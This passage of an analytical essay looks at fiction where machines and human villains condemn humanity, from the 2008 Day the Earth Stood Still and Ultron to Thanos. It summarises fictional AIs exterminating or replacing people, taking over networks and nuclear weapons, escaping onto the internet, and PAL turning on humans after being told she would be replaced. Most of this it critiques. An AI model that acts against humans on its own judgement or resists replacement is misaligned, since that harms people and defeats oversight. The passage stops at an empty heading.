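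This reverses the 1951 film's position that humans could run their own planet as they liked. In the remake, Regina Jackson, the US defence secretary, asks Klaatu why he has come to "our planet", and he disputes that it is theirs. *Misanthropy, Hollywood style* (Black, 2008), a hostile review for the online magazine spiked, quotes the exchange.

Before the 2008 film came out, Patheos asked why aliens would care about damage to the Earth's surface, since it doesn't threaten other planets. Klaatu's answer is that very few planets can support complex life, so his side can't let this one die. That is a reasonable motive for intervening, because if other species matter for their own sake, they deserve protection whoever owns the planet, and outsiders may be the only ones able to provide it. But it would justify only the force needed to stop the damage, and Klaatu's plan to kill all humans goes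 beyond that.

Klaatu also gives humans hardly any warning. He asks to speak to world leaders at the United Nations, but Jackson refuses and sends him for interrogation. After escaping, he meets Mr Wu, an alien who has lived on Earth for decades. Wu reports that humans are destructive and stubborn and will not change, and Klaatu decides to go ahead with the extermination. Moviefone places this decision earlier, when he is kept away from the United Nations. In either version, the public never hears the charge, and the outcome depends mostly on Jackson, who won't let Klaatu speak, and Wu, whom nobody questions. Yet Wu has come to love people and chooses to die with them, which suggests that he left something out of his report.

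Smaller spheres then land around the world to collect animals, which the aliens mean to bring back after the humans have gone. The spheres work like Noah's ark, except that they take no humans. Collecting the animals suggests that the aliens expect the extermination to endanger the very creatures it is meant to protect.

GORT, now 28 feet tall and computer-generated, carries out the sentence. The army moves it to an underground base in Virginia, where it turns into a swarm of tiny machines that consumes the base, trucks, roads and a sports stadium. The swarm, which the filmmakers modelled on locusts, multiplies by devouring everything in its path, as Agent Smith accuses humans of doing.

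The remake makes the robot more destructive but gives it less authority. Gnut was the master, and the robots of 1951 decided for themselves when a planet had broken the peace. GORT judges nobody, and Klaatu can switch it off. The script that Derrickson first read had already dropped the robot police, and he left them out to avoid overtones of fascism. His concern was reasonable, but people under the robot police at least knew the rule and could stay alive by keeping it, while people in the remake have no such rule to follow.

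| | "Farewell to the Master" (1940) | The 1951 film | The 2008 film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | None | Violence that may spread to other planets | Killing the Earth |
| Who is protected | Nobody in particular | Other planets | The Earth and its other species |
| Who judges | Nobody, though Gnut could | Robots, under a rule set by their makers | Klaatu, for a group of civilisations |
| What the machine does | Tries to bring Klaatu back to life | Stands ready to destroy the Earth | Starts to destroy people and what they have built |
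| Whether mercy is possible | Gnut never threatens a punishment | Before an attack, but apparently not after it | Yes, after the killing has begun |

### Barnhardt's plea

In the remake, Helen Benson is a scientist who studies whether life could exist on other planets. She takes Klaatu to her mentor, Professor Barnhardt, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on the evolution of altruism. Barnhardt suggests that the aliens must have some technology that could help. Klaatu replies, "The problem is you. You lack the will to change."

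Barnhardt then asks about Klaatu's own people and learns that they too once faced the loss of their planet and changed drastically to survive. He argues that a species finds the will to change only at the precipice. Humans have just reached it, so their past behaviour is a poor guide to what they will do now, and Klaatu should give them the chance his people had.

Barnhardt's argument is the best anyone makes for humanity in the film because it answers the reason Klaatu has just given. It is still weak evidence that humans would succeed. Klaatu's people survived their crisis, but a species that didn't would not be around to send ambassadors. Klaatu could also reply that waiting puts every other species at risk. But Barnhardt would need to show only that the chance is worth taking, and the aliens have a robot that can stop humans later if they fail. The aliens could also set a deadline, though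 nobody in the film suggests one.

Barnhardt has told Helen to change Klaatu's mind "not with reason but with yourself", but Klaatu isn't persuaded yet. Rey Segovia (2021) reports this advice in *Climate Fiction and its Narratives*, a study of two environmental disaster films, and objects that from this point the film presents Helen mainly as a suffering mother and drops her role as a scientist.

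### Whether the reprieve answers the charge

Helen's stepson, Jacob, has been cold towards her since his father died in the Iraq War. At the grave, Jacob begs Klaatu to bring his father back to life and breaks down when Klaatu says he can't. Helen comforts him, and the two make up. Klaatu sees that there is another side to humans and decides to stop the swarm.

One family's grief has no obvious bearing on whether humans are killing the planet, because people who love their children can also cut down forests, sometimes to feed their families.

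A review on a Baylor University blog, *The Day the Earth Stood Still (Scott Derrickson, 2008)*, offers a better defence. It points out that humans are spared because a child, and therefore anyone, is able to change, not because people are good at heart. This addresses Klaatu's complaint that they lack the will. But Jacob only has to forgive a stepmother who already loves him. To stop harming the climate, billions of people would have to change how they travel, eat and heat their homes. Many would be making sacrifices for the benefit of others, so even people who are able to change may not want to go first.

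Klaatu doesn't seem to trust the change of heart much either. He warns that survival will require sacrifices in how people live, then walks through the swarm to his sphere in Central Park and touches it. This destroys the swarm and, apparently, his body. It also shuts down the world's electronics, stopping cars, ships and oil pumps. The sphere then leaves.

Humans are therefore still punished, but less severely. The shutdown weakens the case for exterminating them, because if Klaatu could stop the machines that do the damage, he never needed to kill their owners. It also casts doubt on his claim that technology isn't the problem, since he ends up removing technology.

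The shutdown is a lighter sentence, but it could still kill a great many people. In the 1951 film, Klaatu made exceptions where a power cut would kill people, but nobody in the remake mentions any for hospitals, water pumps or aircraft. The remake doesn't show how long the shutdown lasts. If it were permanent, most cities would soon run out of food and clean water. The shutdown might not save much wildlife, either, because hungry people without gas or electricity would hunt and burn whatever wood they could find.

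Most survivors also wouldn't know why it had happened. Scarpa cut Klaatu's closing speech because he thought modern audiences wouldn't put up with one. "People don't want to be preached to about the environment," he said. But the people in the film needed to hear it. In the 1951 film, Klaatu tells scientists from many countries what humans have done, what they must stop doing and what will happen if they don't. In the 2008 film, only a handful of people know that he has given humanity a second chance, and he doesn't tell even them what humanity would have to do to take it.

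### Reviews and scholarship

The remake cost $80 million and took $233.1 million worldwide. It was the most popular film in North America on its opening weekend, but audiences polled by the research firm CinemaScore gave it an average of C−, and only 21 per cent of the 194 reviews collected by Rotten Tomatoes were positive. The ticket sales show that people were curious about a film with a famous title and a star, but they are little evidence of whether viewers agreed with Klaatu.

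Some critics objected to the verdict itself. Black wrote that a complaint about humans fighting each other had turned into "a complaint against humans themselves." He thought this spoiled the film as a thriller, because viewers cannot fear for a civilisation that the film presents as hardly worth saving. First Things' *The Day the Earth Stood Still*, a short piece in a conservative religious magazine, accused the film of treating humans as the enemy of the Earth and as worth no more than shrimp or squid. That accusation fits the original verdict fairly well, since the spheres save animals and leave people behind, but it fits the ending less well, because Klaatu gives up his life for people he could have left to the swarm.

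Scientific American's reviewer liked the remake much more and thought nearly all the changes were improvements, though he found the environmental theme heavy-handed. He saw the 1951 Klaatu as a Christ figure who dies, rises and ascends into the sky. Reeves compared his version of Klaatu to the God of the Old Testament, who sends the Flood, and said the character becomes gentler and more forgiving by the end, like the God of the New Testament.

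Rey Segovia thinks this religious pattern is the film's problem. She compares the swarm to the plague of locusts in Egypt and argues that the story turns an environmental crisis into a matter of guilt and redemption. The audience learns that humanity has sinned and that love may save it, but hears nothing about the economic system she holds responsible. Capitalism can't be the whole explanation, since the Soviet Union also did enormous environmental damage, draining much of the Aral Sea to irrigate cotton. But she is right that the film never addresses who causes the harm or why. Klaatu's "you" includes both an oil executive and an eight-year-old boy, and neither could learn from it what to do differently.

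## Ultron and other machine judges, 2011 to 2026

Few machine judges since 2008 have accused humans of harming the Earth as plainly as Klaatu did. The best known, Ultron in *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), hardly mentions the environment, although people often remember him as its defender. Most later ones accuse humans of destroying themselves, or don't accuse them of anything.

### A machine that loves life, 2011

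In Daniel H. Wilson's novel *Robopocalypse* (2011), an artificial mind called Archos wakes in an underground laboratory and talks to the man who made it, Nicholas Wasserman. Worlds Without End, a science fiction website, reprints the start of the chapter, including its epigraph from Wasserman, "We're more than animals." Archos finds living things fascinating and wants to study them, but it tells Wasserman that humans are biological machines for making ever cleverer tools, and that they have done their job now that they have made their successor. It tells him "You have expired" and then kills him.

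Archos takes over the world's networked machines with the Precursor Virus, so in this novel the machine spreads like a disease. At first people notice only glitches, such as a child's "smart" toys behaving menacingly. Then, at a moment later known as Zero Hour, machines attack people everywhere.

Archos's main charge against humans is that they are out of date. This is a much worse argument than condemning them for the damage they do to other species, as a machine that valued life might well do. Nobody designed humans to build computers, so building them can't have fulfilled humanity's purpose. Even if it had, people do not usually think that a parent's life loses its value when a child turns out cleverer. Archos's love of life also counts against killing humans, who are living things too and at least as interesting as the others. Archos seems to partly accept this, because it keeps some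 people alive in camps to experiment on and records the deeds of those who resist.

The novel fits the trope because Archos condemns all of humankind and kills most of it, but it only leans towards condemning humans on ecological grounds. In *Mind of life*, which introduces an extract from the sequel, *Robogenesis*, Wilson (2014) wrote that the natural world makes "a wonderful contrast" with humanity and its technology. That contrast places Archos, as a piece of technology, on the same side as the people it attacks.

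### "Peace in our time"

In *Age of Ultron*, Tony Stark, the inventor who fights as Iron Man, starts work on Ultron after a vision in which his fellow Avengers die. He wants "a suit of armor around the world" to keep out alien invaders, so that the team can stop fighting. He calls this "peace in our time", a common misquotation of what British prime minister Neville Chamberlain said after meeting Hitler in 1938, a year before the Second World War. Stark persuades the physicist Bruce Banner to help him in secret. When the others find out, Captain America objects that whenever someone tries to win a war before it starts, innocent people die.

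Ultron comes to life while the Avengers are at a party upstairs. J.A.R.V.I.S., the program that runs Stark's household, says that Ultron is in distress and offers to contact Stark. Ultron asks why J.A.R.V.I.S. calls Stark "sir". According to *Marvels The Avengers (May 2012)*, on the fan site Marvel Heroes Library, Ultron then studies databases on the Avengers and humanity and concludes that he must wipe out humans to bring peace.

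A few minutes later, he makes a narrower charge against the Avengers. He calls them killers and complains that they want to protect the world without letting it change. In the version on TV Tropes, he ends by saying the only path to peace is "the Avengers' extinction." At this point he is condemning half a dozen people, and he claims to do it for everyone else.

Conciliar Post (2015), a Christian website, describes Ultron's mission as one "defined only in sound-bites" and too big for him to carry out. This explains Stark's mistake well. Stark took peace to mean a world where people were safe enough for him to retire, but the slogan doesn't mention people, so a planet with no people and no wars would satisfy it. Colossus made a similar mistake when it kept the peace by threatening cities, but it left most people alive. In "What If... Ultron Won?", a 2021 episode of an animated Marvel series,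 Ultron gets his way, goes on to kill everything in the universe, and then has nothing left to do.

### Noah and the meteor

Ultron recruits Wanda and Pietro Maximoff, twins with superhuman powers who hate Stark because one of his company's weapons killed their parents. They turn against Ultron when Wanda reads his mind and sees that he plans to wipe out humanity. He defends himself to Pietro, but sources differ on the wording of their exchange.

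The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction quotes Ultron as saying that the human race "had every opportunity to improve," while Shmoop gives the line as "will have every opportunity to improve." Pietro then asks, "And if they don't?", and Ultron replies, "Ask Noah." The Encyclopedia mistakenly includes Pietro's question in Ultron's speech. Shmoop's wording is almost certainly right, because "And if they don't?" makes sense only as a question about the future.

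The difference affects what Ultron is accusing people of. If humans *had* every opportunity, he is punishing them for failing. If they *will have* every opportunity, he hasn't yet convicted them, and the disaster seems to be the test. He goes on to say that when the Earth starts to settle, "God throws a stone at it," and asks how humanity can be saved "if it's not allowed to evolve".

This is poor biology. Natural selection can improve a species' fit to its surroundings only if the survivors have a useful trait they can pass on. The people who survived a giant impact would mostly be those who happened to be far from it and close to stored food, and they couldn't pass those advantages on genetically. The dinosaurs' extinction did make room for larger mammals, but those mammals took millions of years to evolve, and the small mammals that survived the impact were not better than the dinosaurs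 in any sense that Ultron could use as a moral standard.

The stone Ultron means to drop is a large part of the capital of Sokovia, an invented country in eastern Europe, which he lifts into the sky with a machine built beneath it. In the film, Stark's computer warns that a fall from high enough would cause a global extinction, but the impact would be far too weak. If the rock weighed a billion tonnes and fell 20 kilometres, it would hit the ground with about as much energy as the largest hydrogen bomb ever tested, a catastrophe for Sokovia and its neighbours. The asteroid that killed off the dinosaurs was more than a thousand times as heavy and travelled about thirty times as fast. Because energy rises with the square of speed, it struck with over a million times as much energy as the city would. Engines could drive the city down faster, but hardly fast enough to cause a global extinction.

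### Stark's child

Ultron talks about humanity, but he loses his temper about Stark. While buying metal from the arms dealer Ulysses Klaue, he repeats one of Stark's sayings without realising it, and Klaue concludes that Stark made him. Ultron cuts off Klaue's arm, then shouts that Stark is a sickness, applying to one man the language of disease that Agent Smith used for the whole human species.

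Joss Whedon, who wrote and directed *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, told interviewers that Ultron's anger came first. He told SFX magazine, as quoted in ComicBook.com's *Joss Whedon*, that he wanted a "completely irrational" robot who could say "all the logical robot things" and then have "hissy fits". In Empire's *Joss Whedon Talks Avengers*, he called Ultron "genuinely disturbed" and "not a creature of logic".

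Whedon still saw some merit in Ultron's complaints. In another interview, reported in The Mary Sue's *Joss Whedon Talks Changes To Ultron & Why He Couldn’t Use Hank Pym*, he said that Ultron "has a point" when he speaks, but that the point has nothing to do with why he behaves as he does. Ultron hates the Avengers for bringing him into the world, and he doesn't understand how much he hates humanity. Whedon also told reporters on the set that viewers should feel Ultron "will never understand that he's not the hero", according to Uproxx's *Joss Whedon on creating his beautiful monster for ‘Avengers’*.

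In the comics, where Ultron first appeared in 1968, his creator was another scientist, Hank Pym. Whedon made Stark the creator instead, partly because another director was already using Pym and partly because he wanted Ultron to be the Avengers' own creation. A Conciliar Post writer reads the film as a story about a controlling father and a heartbroken teenager, citing a speech in which Ultron forgets the word "children" and calls them "smaller people". The writer thinks he forgets the word because he doesn't want to be a child.

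In the same speech, Ultron says that people make children to replace them and help them end, which gives him another reason for killing humans. He returns to the idea of replacement when he tells Natasha Romanoff, a captive Avenger, about the "new man" who will rebuild the world. Shmoop takes the new man to be whoever survives, but Ultron may well mean himself, since he immediately adds, "I was meant to be new", and has just lost the synthetic body he was building for himself. Once the city is in the air, he says that when the dust settles, the only thing living in the world will be metal. Theme Ontology's database entry on the film's themes, *Avengers: Age of Ultron story*, gives his aim as making machines the dominant beings on Earth.

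Ultron has at least four reasons for attacking humanity, and they conflict. Killing everyone would bring peace, but evolution needs survivors. Revenge on Stark would require harming only Stark. If Ultron wants machines to replace humans, he is lying when he talks about giving humans a chance to improve. He may change his mind as his plans fail, since he becomes more extreme after the Avengers steal his new body. More likely, Whedon wrote him as angry and unable to say why, so he uses whatever grand idea comes to mind.

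### Why people remember him as an environmentalist

None of Ultron's four reasons is about protecting nature. In his best-known speeches, he doesn't mention forests, pollution or the climate, and the only animals he mentions are the dinosaurs. He admires their extinction, even though the impact that killed them also wiped out about three quarters of all species.

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes Ultron's mission as saving the planet. In a 2015 review of *Avengers: Age of Ultron* for Philosophy Now, Raffaele Alberto Ventura mentions *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* and says that sooner or later the machine decides it can save the planet only by subjugating or destroying the human race. None of the three films supports this very well. In *The Terminator*, Skynet attacks because it sees humans as a threat, and the machines in *The Matrix* use humans as a source of energy. Ventura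 seems to have remembered the trope and fitted the films to it.

Viewers of *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015) can easily mistake Ultron for a machine that condemns humanity. When Wanda asks whether he has come to end the Avengers, he replies, "I've come to save the world. But also...yeah." The "world" can mean the planet or the people on it. Captain America adds to the impression with the film's clearest charge against humanity, when he tells the team that Ultron thinks humans are "what's wrong with the world" and that they have to find out whether he is right.

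The Avengers answer by refusing to blow up the flying city until they have evacuated it. Like Morpheus's rescue in *The Matrix*, this shows only that some people are brave and loyal. But it does answer Ultron's remark about killers, because he had accused the Avengers themselves, and they risk their lives to avoid killing anyone.

### Vision's answer

Stark and Banner upload J.A.R.V.I.S. into the synthetic body that Ultron wanted, and Thor brings it to life as Vision, who joins the Avengers. Vision is as much a machine as Ultron and at least as powerful, so the two are equals when they disagree about humans.

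Vision and Ultron argue about humans in a wood after the battle, when only one of Ultron's bodies is left. Vision says that humans are odd because they think order and chaos are opposites and try to control what they can't. But he finds grace in their failings, and thinks Ultron missed it. When Ultron says that humans are doomed, Vision agrees, but says that "a thing isn't beautiful because it lasts" and that it is a privilege to be among them. Ultron calls him naive, and Vision destroys him.

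Vision's reply is better than most heroes' in these stories because it doesn't depend on humans being good. Barnhardt had to argue that people would change, and Klaatu had to see some evidence of it. Vision concedes the facts but rejects Ultron's standard, denying that a species has to improve, or even survive, to be worth having. His answer would not satisfy someone with a real environmental complaint, who might reasonably care more about human failings than about the grace in them. It does answer Ultron, who never speaks for other species and would have no need to kill humans if they were doomed anyway.

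Vision also pities Ultron. Conciliar Post quotes him as saying "He is in pain" to explain why he doesn't want to destroy Ultron. Vision destroys him because Ultron is dangerous, without passing judgment on machines in general.

BrainFacts' *building ultron the rise of rogue ai* suggests that Vision turned out differently from Ultron because he inherited the ethics J.A.R.V.I.S. had learned over years of working with people, and draws the lesson "raise your children well." Conciliar Post points out that Stark and Banner were just as hasty and secretive with Vision as with Ultron, and credits Thor, who wanted only someone to guard a dangerous gem. The explanations are compatible, since Ultron had no upbringing beyond reading the whole of human history in a few minutes, and his job was to bring peace, which is much more ambitious than guarding a gem.

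### Machines that want better people

In *I Am Mother* (2019), a patient and kind machine pursues Ultron's idea of a fresh start. A robot called Mother raises a girl, Daughter, from a frozen embryo in a bunker that stores thousands more. Mother teaches her ballet and moral philosophy and tells her that everyone outside is dead. A wounded woman arrives and says that robots are killing people. Daughter eventually learns that Mother controls those robots and caused the extinction. Mother had decided that humans were destroying themselves, and she wanted to replace them with people she had raised to be better.

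In *I Am Mother*, an episode of their film podcast, Wright and Nelson compare Mother with Colossus, which imposes itself on people, and find her more disturbing because she "genuinely wants what's best for humanity". She takes more care than Ultron over who will come next. But her plan undermines her reason for killing everyone. If people turn out well when they are raised well, as she believes, she could have helped raise the children who were already alive and let the adults die of old age.

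Mother also decides for herself what counts as better. Daughter finds human remains in the incinerator and records of an earlier child who failed Mother's tests, which the people outside were never given. The final test is whether Daughter will take responsibility for her newborn brother. When she does, Mother hands her the bunker.

In *Atlas* (2024), a robot called Harlan leads an uprising that kills millions of people and then escapes to another planet. He plans to return, kill most of humanity and let machines guide the survivors, because he thinks humans will otherwise destroy themselves. This is VIKI's argument from *I, Robot* with far more deaths, and it has the same flaw, since Harlan's record as a guardian is worse than that of the people he wants to replace. The heroine, Atlas Shepherd, fights him with the help of another AI, Smith, which runs her armoured suit and which she learns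 to trust.

The plainest complaint about overpopulation comes from the television series *The 100* (2014–2020), in which a scientist builds an AI called A.L.I.E. to make life better. A.L.I.E. decides that the basic problem is too many people and starts a nuclear war. Overpopulation could be a complaint about harm to the environment or to human welfare, but a nuclear war would damage both. Decades later, A.L.I.E. becomes a guardian. It offers the survivors a simulated city where nobody feels pain, but has to take over their minds to keep them there.

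### Machines that listen

In some recent stories, the machine studies people before it judges humanity. In the comedy *Superintelligence* (2020), an AI can't choose between saving, enslaving and destroying humanity, so it spends three days studying one average woman, Carol Peters. She puts the happiness of the man she loves ahead of her own, and the AI decides in humanity's favour. One woman's behaviour is weak evidence about everybody, as one grieving family's was for Klaatu, and it would have been just as weak if she had been selfish.

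PAL, the phone assistant in the animated film *The Mitchells vs. the Machines* (2021), has her robots round people up to launch them into space. Her inventor had announced that he was replacing her, and she resents the way people treat their phones. She lets humans explain why they deserve saving, but they don't persuade her. A family whose members can barely talk to each other defeats her by dropping her in a glass of water. Her story overlaps with the slave-revolt story, but she condemns everyone, including people who never owned one of her phones.

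In the animated series *Terminator Zero* (2024), a scientist in Tokyo builds an AI called Kokoro to stop Skynet, and it questions him about whether humans are worth protecting. Skynet never asked that question in the first films. Stephan Lee (2024), in *Terminator Zero Ending Explained*, presents the series as being about both whether humanity can be saved and whether it should be.

In the film *Mercy* (2026), an actual AI judge tries a detective for his wife's murder and gives him ninety minutes to prove his innocence. The film falls outside the trope because the accused is one man rather than humanity. The arrangement is harsh, but the detective knows the charge and can produce evidence, unlike the people Klaatu judges.

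### Machines that hardly bother with reasons

The Entity, the enemy in *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) and *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), began as a cyberweapon. In the first film it falsifies information until nobody knows what to believe, while governments compete to control it. In the second it takes over the nuclear weapons of one country after another and looks for a bunker where it can survive the war it plans to start.

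The Entity never explains what humans have done wrong, and it applies no standard to them. Self-defence is a possible motive, since people are trying to capture or destroy it, but killing everybody seems to go well beyond that. Some humans worship it and hope it will wipe the world clean, so the moral judgment comes from its followers. On a strict reading, the Entity therefore does not fit the trope.

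Ultron returned this autumn in the television series *VisionQuest*, in which programs appear in human form inside Vision's mind. In the early episodes he is a charming bearded man who occasionally talks about killing all humanity. In the fifth he tricks Vision into lending him a body and gets access to the internet. Even then, George (2026) writes in *VisionQuest Episode 5 Review*, "we don't quite understand Ultron's end goal." Hense (2026), in *Disney+'s "VisionQuest"*, assumes that he still wants to end humanity, but notes that he now admires the way artists convey suffering. Jocasta, another artificial being, says that humanity has infected him. Ultron seems to be enjoying the kind of infection that Agent Smith feared.

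### What changed

| Machine | Charge against humans | What it does or plans | Does it fit the trope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archos, *Robopocalypse* (2011) | They are obsolete | Kills most people, studies some | Yes |
| Ultron, *Age of Ultron* (2015) | It varies: violence, weakness, failure to evolve | Tries to cause an extinction | Yes |
| A.L.I.E., *The 100* (2014–2020) | There are too many of them | Culls, then controls | Yes |
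| Mother, *I Am Mother* (2019) | They destroy themselves | Kills and replaces them | Yes |
| The AI in *Superintelligence* (2020) | None yet | Acquits them | Only as a threat |
| PAL, *The Mitchells vs. the Machines* (2021) | They mistreat their devices | Tries to send them into space | Yes, mixed with a slave revolt |
| Harlan, *Atlas* (2024) | They destroy themselves | Plans to cull and guide them | Yes |
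| The Entity, *Mission: Impossible* (2023 and 2025) | None stated | Tries to start a nuclear war | No |
| Ultron, *VisionQuest* (2026) | Unclear | Escapes, with an unknown goal | Unclear |

These examples are well known rather than representative, so they can't show how common each charge has become. In these examples, though, the machines accuse humans of self-destruction more often than of damaging nature, and none kills people mainly for the sake of other species. A.L.I.E. comes closest in what it accuses humans of, and Archos in what it feels. The newest machines, the Entity and the Ultron of *VisionQuest*, explain themselves the least.

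Screenwriters have practical reasons to base a machine's motive on human self-destruction rather than environmental damage. A machine that wants to save people from themselves can be sympathetic, like Mother, and its makers could plausibly have given it that goal by accident. If a machine cares more about the environment than about people, the script has to explain why. The environmental case also requires a speech, and Scarpa decided in 2008 that audiences would not sit through one. Marvel included such a speech in *Avengers: Infinity War* (2018), but gave it to Thanos, an alien who says that there are too many people and too few resources.

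## Human villains who pass the same sentence, 1998 to 2020

Between 1998 and 2020, fewer fictional machines condemned humans for environmental damage, while human villains did so more often. In popular thrillers and films, scientists, billionaires and the alien Thanos made the case against humanity. These stories fall outside the trope because the villain isn't a machine, but several of the villains make Agent Smith's argument almost word for word.

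### Three man-made viruses

Tom Clancy's thriller *Rainbow Six* came out in August 1998, eight months before *The Matrix*. John Brightling, the head of a biotechnology company, thinks of humans as a disease of the planet. He and his colleagues modify the Ebola virus and plan to release it through the cooling system of the Olympic stadium in Sydney, so that spectators will carry it home. They also plan to offer the survivors a fake vaccine that kills them and keep the real one for themselves. Athitakis (1998) noted in a Salon review that this plan emerges only about halfway through the 700-page book.

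The plan fails because Dmitriy Popov, a former KGB officer working for Brightling, finds out what it is and goes to the authorities. John Clark, who leads a counter-terrorist team, doubts that a court would convict the conspirators, so he condemns them without a trial, as they had condemned everyone else. He destroys their base in the Amazon, takes their clothes and leaves them in the rainforest to die. The ending mocks people who claim to love nature but can't survive in it, though being helpless in a forest doesn't make them wrong that it is disappearing.

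Crake, in Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake* (2003), is a genetic engineer at a drug company. He tells his friend Jimmy that demand for resources will soon exceed supply. He blames human nature and designs a replacement species, the Crakers, who eat leaves, mate only in season and have little to fight over. Then he hides a lethal virus in a pill marketed for better sex and health, and nearly everybody dies. Crake has made Jimmy immune so that somebody can look after the Crakers. He cuts the throat of Oryx, the woman they both love, in front of Jimmy. Jimmy then shoots him, as Crake seems to have planned.

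Unlike Smith, Crake says which human traits cause the trouble and tries to remove them. He tries to breed religion and art out of the Crakers, but by the end of the book they have built a figure of Jimmy and are chanting to it.

Bertrand Zobrist, the geneticist in Dan Brown's novel *Inferno* (2013), believes that overpopulation will soon destroy humanity. He argues that the Black Death made the Renaissance possible by thinning the population. In the 2016 film, he describes a switch that would kill half the people on Earth, and says that if nobody throws it, humanity will be extinct in a hundred years. Anyone who accepts that these are the only two outcomes will find it hard to leave the switch alone, but Zobrist doesn't prove that they are.

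Zobrist kills himself early in both versions to keep his pursuers from learning where he has hidden his virus. In the novel, his pursuers arrive too late, and the virus has already spread around the world. It makes a random third of people infertile but kills nobody. In the film it is a deadly plague, and the heroes contain it. The novel's ending is much more uncomfortable, because Zobrist succeeds by violating billions of people without killing them. Women had about 2.5 children on average in 2013. If a third of them could have none and the rest didn't change their plans, the average would fall to about 1.7, and the population would eventually shrink. The actual average has since dropped to around replacement level.

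### Valentine's fever

Richmond Valentine, the technology billionaire in *Kingsman: The Secret Service* (2014), comes closest to Smith's wording. In a speech quoted in Genealogies of Modernity's *Action Movies and the Ethics of Climate Malthusianism* (2020), he compares climate change to a body raising its temperature to fight an infection: "Global warming is the fever, mankind is the virus." He says that either the host kills the virus or the virus kills the host, so the only hope is a cull. In its headline, White's Empire article *New Trailer For Kingsman* called Valentine "the cure", which is what Smith called himself.

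Valentine, in *Kingsman: The Secret Service* (2014), explains better than Smith in *The Matrix* (1999) why he rejects milder remedies. He says he spent years and billions of dollars on research and lobbying and gave up because none of it worked. He then gives away SIM cards that can broadcast a signal that makes people attack one another. The politicians and rich people he has chosen to save get protective implants in their necks, and some of them shelter in his Arctic base.

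Valentine's choice of survivors undermines his argument. Rich people cause far more than their share of greenhouse gas emissions, so killing the poorer half of humanity would leave most of the problem in place. By his own logic, his guests would be better targets. The heroes kill the guests by setting off the implants, and a young spy called Eggsy then kills Valentine, as the thriller writer Graeme Shimmin recounts.

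### Thanos and the finite universe

In *Avengers: Infinity War* (2018), Thanos collects six magical stones that will let him kill half the population of the universe with a snap of his fingers. His home planet collapsed after its people used up their resources, and he had proposed killing half of them at random to prevent this. He has since killed half the people on one planet after another. His reasoning, which he calls "a simple calculus", is that resources are finite, so life that grows without limit will destroy itself.

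Knowing that resources are limited doesn't establish how close the limit is or how many people should live within it. If Thanos had halved the human population in 2018, about 3.85 billion people would have remained, roughly as many as in 1972. Paul Ehrlich was already warning of overpopulation in *The Population Bomb* when there were only about 3.5 billion. The population took about 46 years to double after 1972, so Thanos's remedy might last less than half a century. A writer for The Conversation noticed a further problem in the sequel, *Avengers: Endgame* (2019), which reveals that Thanos removed half of all living things. If half the crops and fish are gone too, each survivor's share of them is no larger than before.

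Thanos's evidence is also weak. He tells his adopted daughter, Gamora, that children on her planet have had "full bellies" since he killed half its people. But the earlier Marvel film *Guardians of the Galaxy* (2014) lists her as the last survivor of her people, so he may be lying or misinformed. When Gamora objects that he can't know his plan is necessary, he says he is the only one who knows. A Gizmodo writer, who misattributes the objection to Tony Stark, thinks it identifies the plan's central problem and that Thanos has no interest in debating it.

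Thanos weeps as he sacrifices Gamora to get one of the stones. He kills half of all life, retires to a farm and destroys the stones, and Thor beheads him. In *Endgame* an earlier version of Thanos travels forward in time and sees that the survivors haven't accepted their loss. He decides to destroy the whole universe and make a new one whose inhabitants will be grateful. He has dropped his argument about resources, since killing everyone would leave no survivors to benefit from having more. Stark uses the stones to kill him before he can carry out the plan.

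### Emma Russell's monsters

In *Godzilla: King of the Monsters* (2019), the biologist Emma Russell helps free the Titans, giant creatures that have been asleep around the world. Her speech, which the fan site Wikizilla reproduces, blames humans for overpopulation, pollution, war and a mass extinction. She says "We are the infection" and describes the Titans as the fever. Valentine also spoke of a fever, but he used it as a reason to cull humans before the planet did, while Emma wants it to run its course. She believes humans will die with the planet unless the Titans restore its balance, so she is trying to save her own species as well as others.

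Emma's son died during an earlier Titan attack, and Alan Jonah, a former British army officer who despises humanity, has won her over. Her plan goes wrong because Ghidorah, the most powerful creature she releases, comes from another planet. He takes control of the other Titans and makes them destroy everything. Emma's daughter, Madison, turns against her, and Emma changes her mind and dies luring Ghidorah away from her family.

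News clippings in the film's closing credits report that nature is recovering wherever the surviving Titans have settled. Emma is therefore right about what is harming the planet and largely right about the remedy, though many people have died as a result of her plan.

### What changes when the judge is a machine

| Judge | Does the judge belong to the condemned? | Who is spared | Doubt or grief | Does the story accept the diagnosis? |
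|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightling | Yes | His fellow conspirators | Neither | Hardly |
| Crake | Yes | Jimmy, to look after the Crakers | No clear sign of either | Largely |
| Zobrist | Yes | Whoever chance spares | Neither | The novel does, more than the film |
| Valentine | Yes | The rich and powerful people he picks | Squeamish about blood, but no doubt | Nobody disputes it |
| Thanos | Partly, since he condemns all peoples | Whoever chance spares | Grieves, but doesn't doubt | Nobody refutes it |
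| Emma Russell | Yes | Colleagues who reach shelter | Both, and she changes her mind | Yes |

A human villain who calls humanity a disease has to justify his own survival. Brightling and Valentine have no good reason for saving themselves and their friends. By doing so, they go from judging the whole species to choosing which people should live, and they choose people like themselves. Thanos avoids this favoritism by choosing at random, which may be why some viewers find him fair. Smith, VIKI and Ultron don't have to justify their own survival because they aren't human.

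A machine also seems to have no past that might have distorted its judgement. Viewers can attribute Emma's conclusions to grief for her son, and Thanos's to grief for his planet. Smith's hatred and Ultron's anger distort their judgement just as much, but audiences don't expect those feelings in a machine, so a scriptwriter has to reveal them.

A machine also has the advantage of scale, since it can run thousands of robots without having to persuade any of them. Brightling, by contrast, needs dozens of helpers, and one frightened man is enough to stop him. Emma's own daughter works against her, and in the novel of *Inferno*, Zobrist's lover tries to prevent the release of his virus. Valentine's guests would eventually need farmers, but a machine may not need food or breathable air, so it could kill everybody and keep running.

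Replacing the human with a machine removes the betrayal. Crake destroys his friend's world and Thanos kills his daughter, and their stories get much of their force from what they give up, whereas Smith gives up nothing. Of these six, only Emma changes her mind, while the alien Klaatu and the AI in *Superintelligence* both decide to spare humanity, even though one might expect humans to be easier to persuade than machines.

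The people of the future in Christopher Nolan's film *Tenet* (2020) have the strongest grievance of all the villains. Because their "oceans rose and their rivers ran dry", they send the parts of a weapon back in time to wipe out the generations responsible. They were harmed by the people they want to kill, which no machine in these stories can claim when it speaks for the Earth. The attack would still kill children who had polluted nothing, and would probably prevent the attackers from being born.

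### Whether these villains discredit environmentalism

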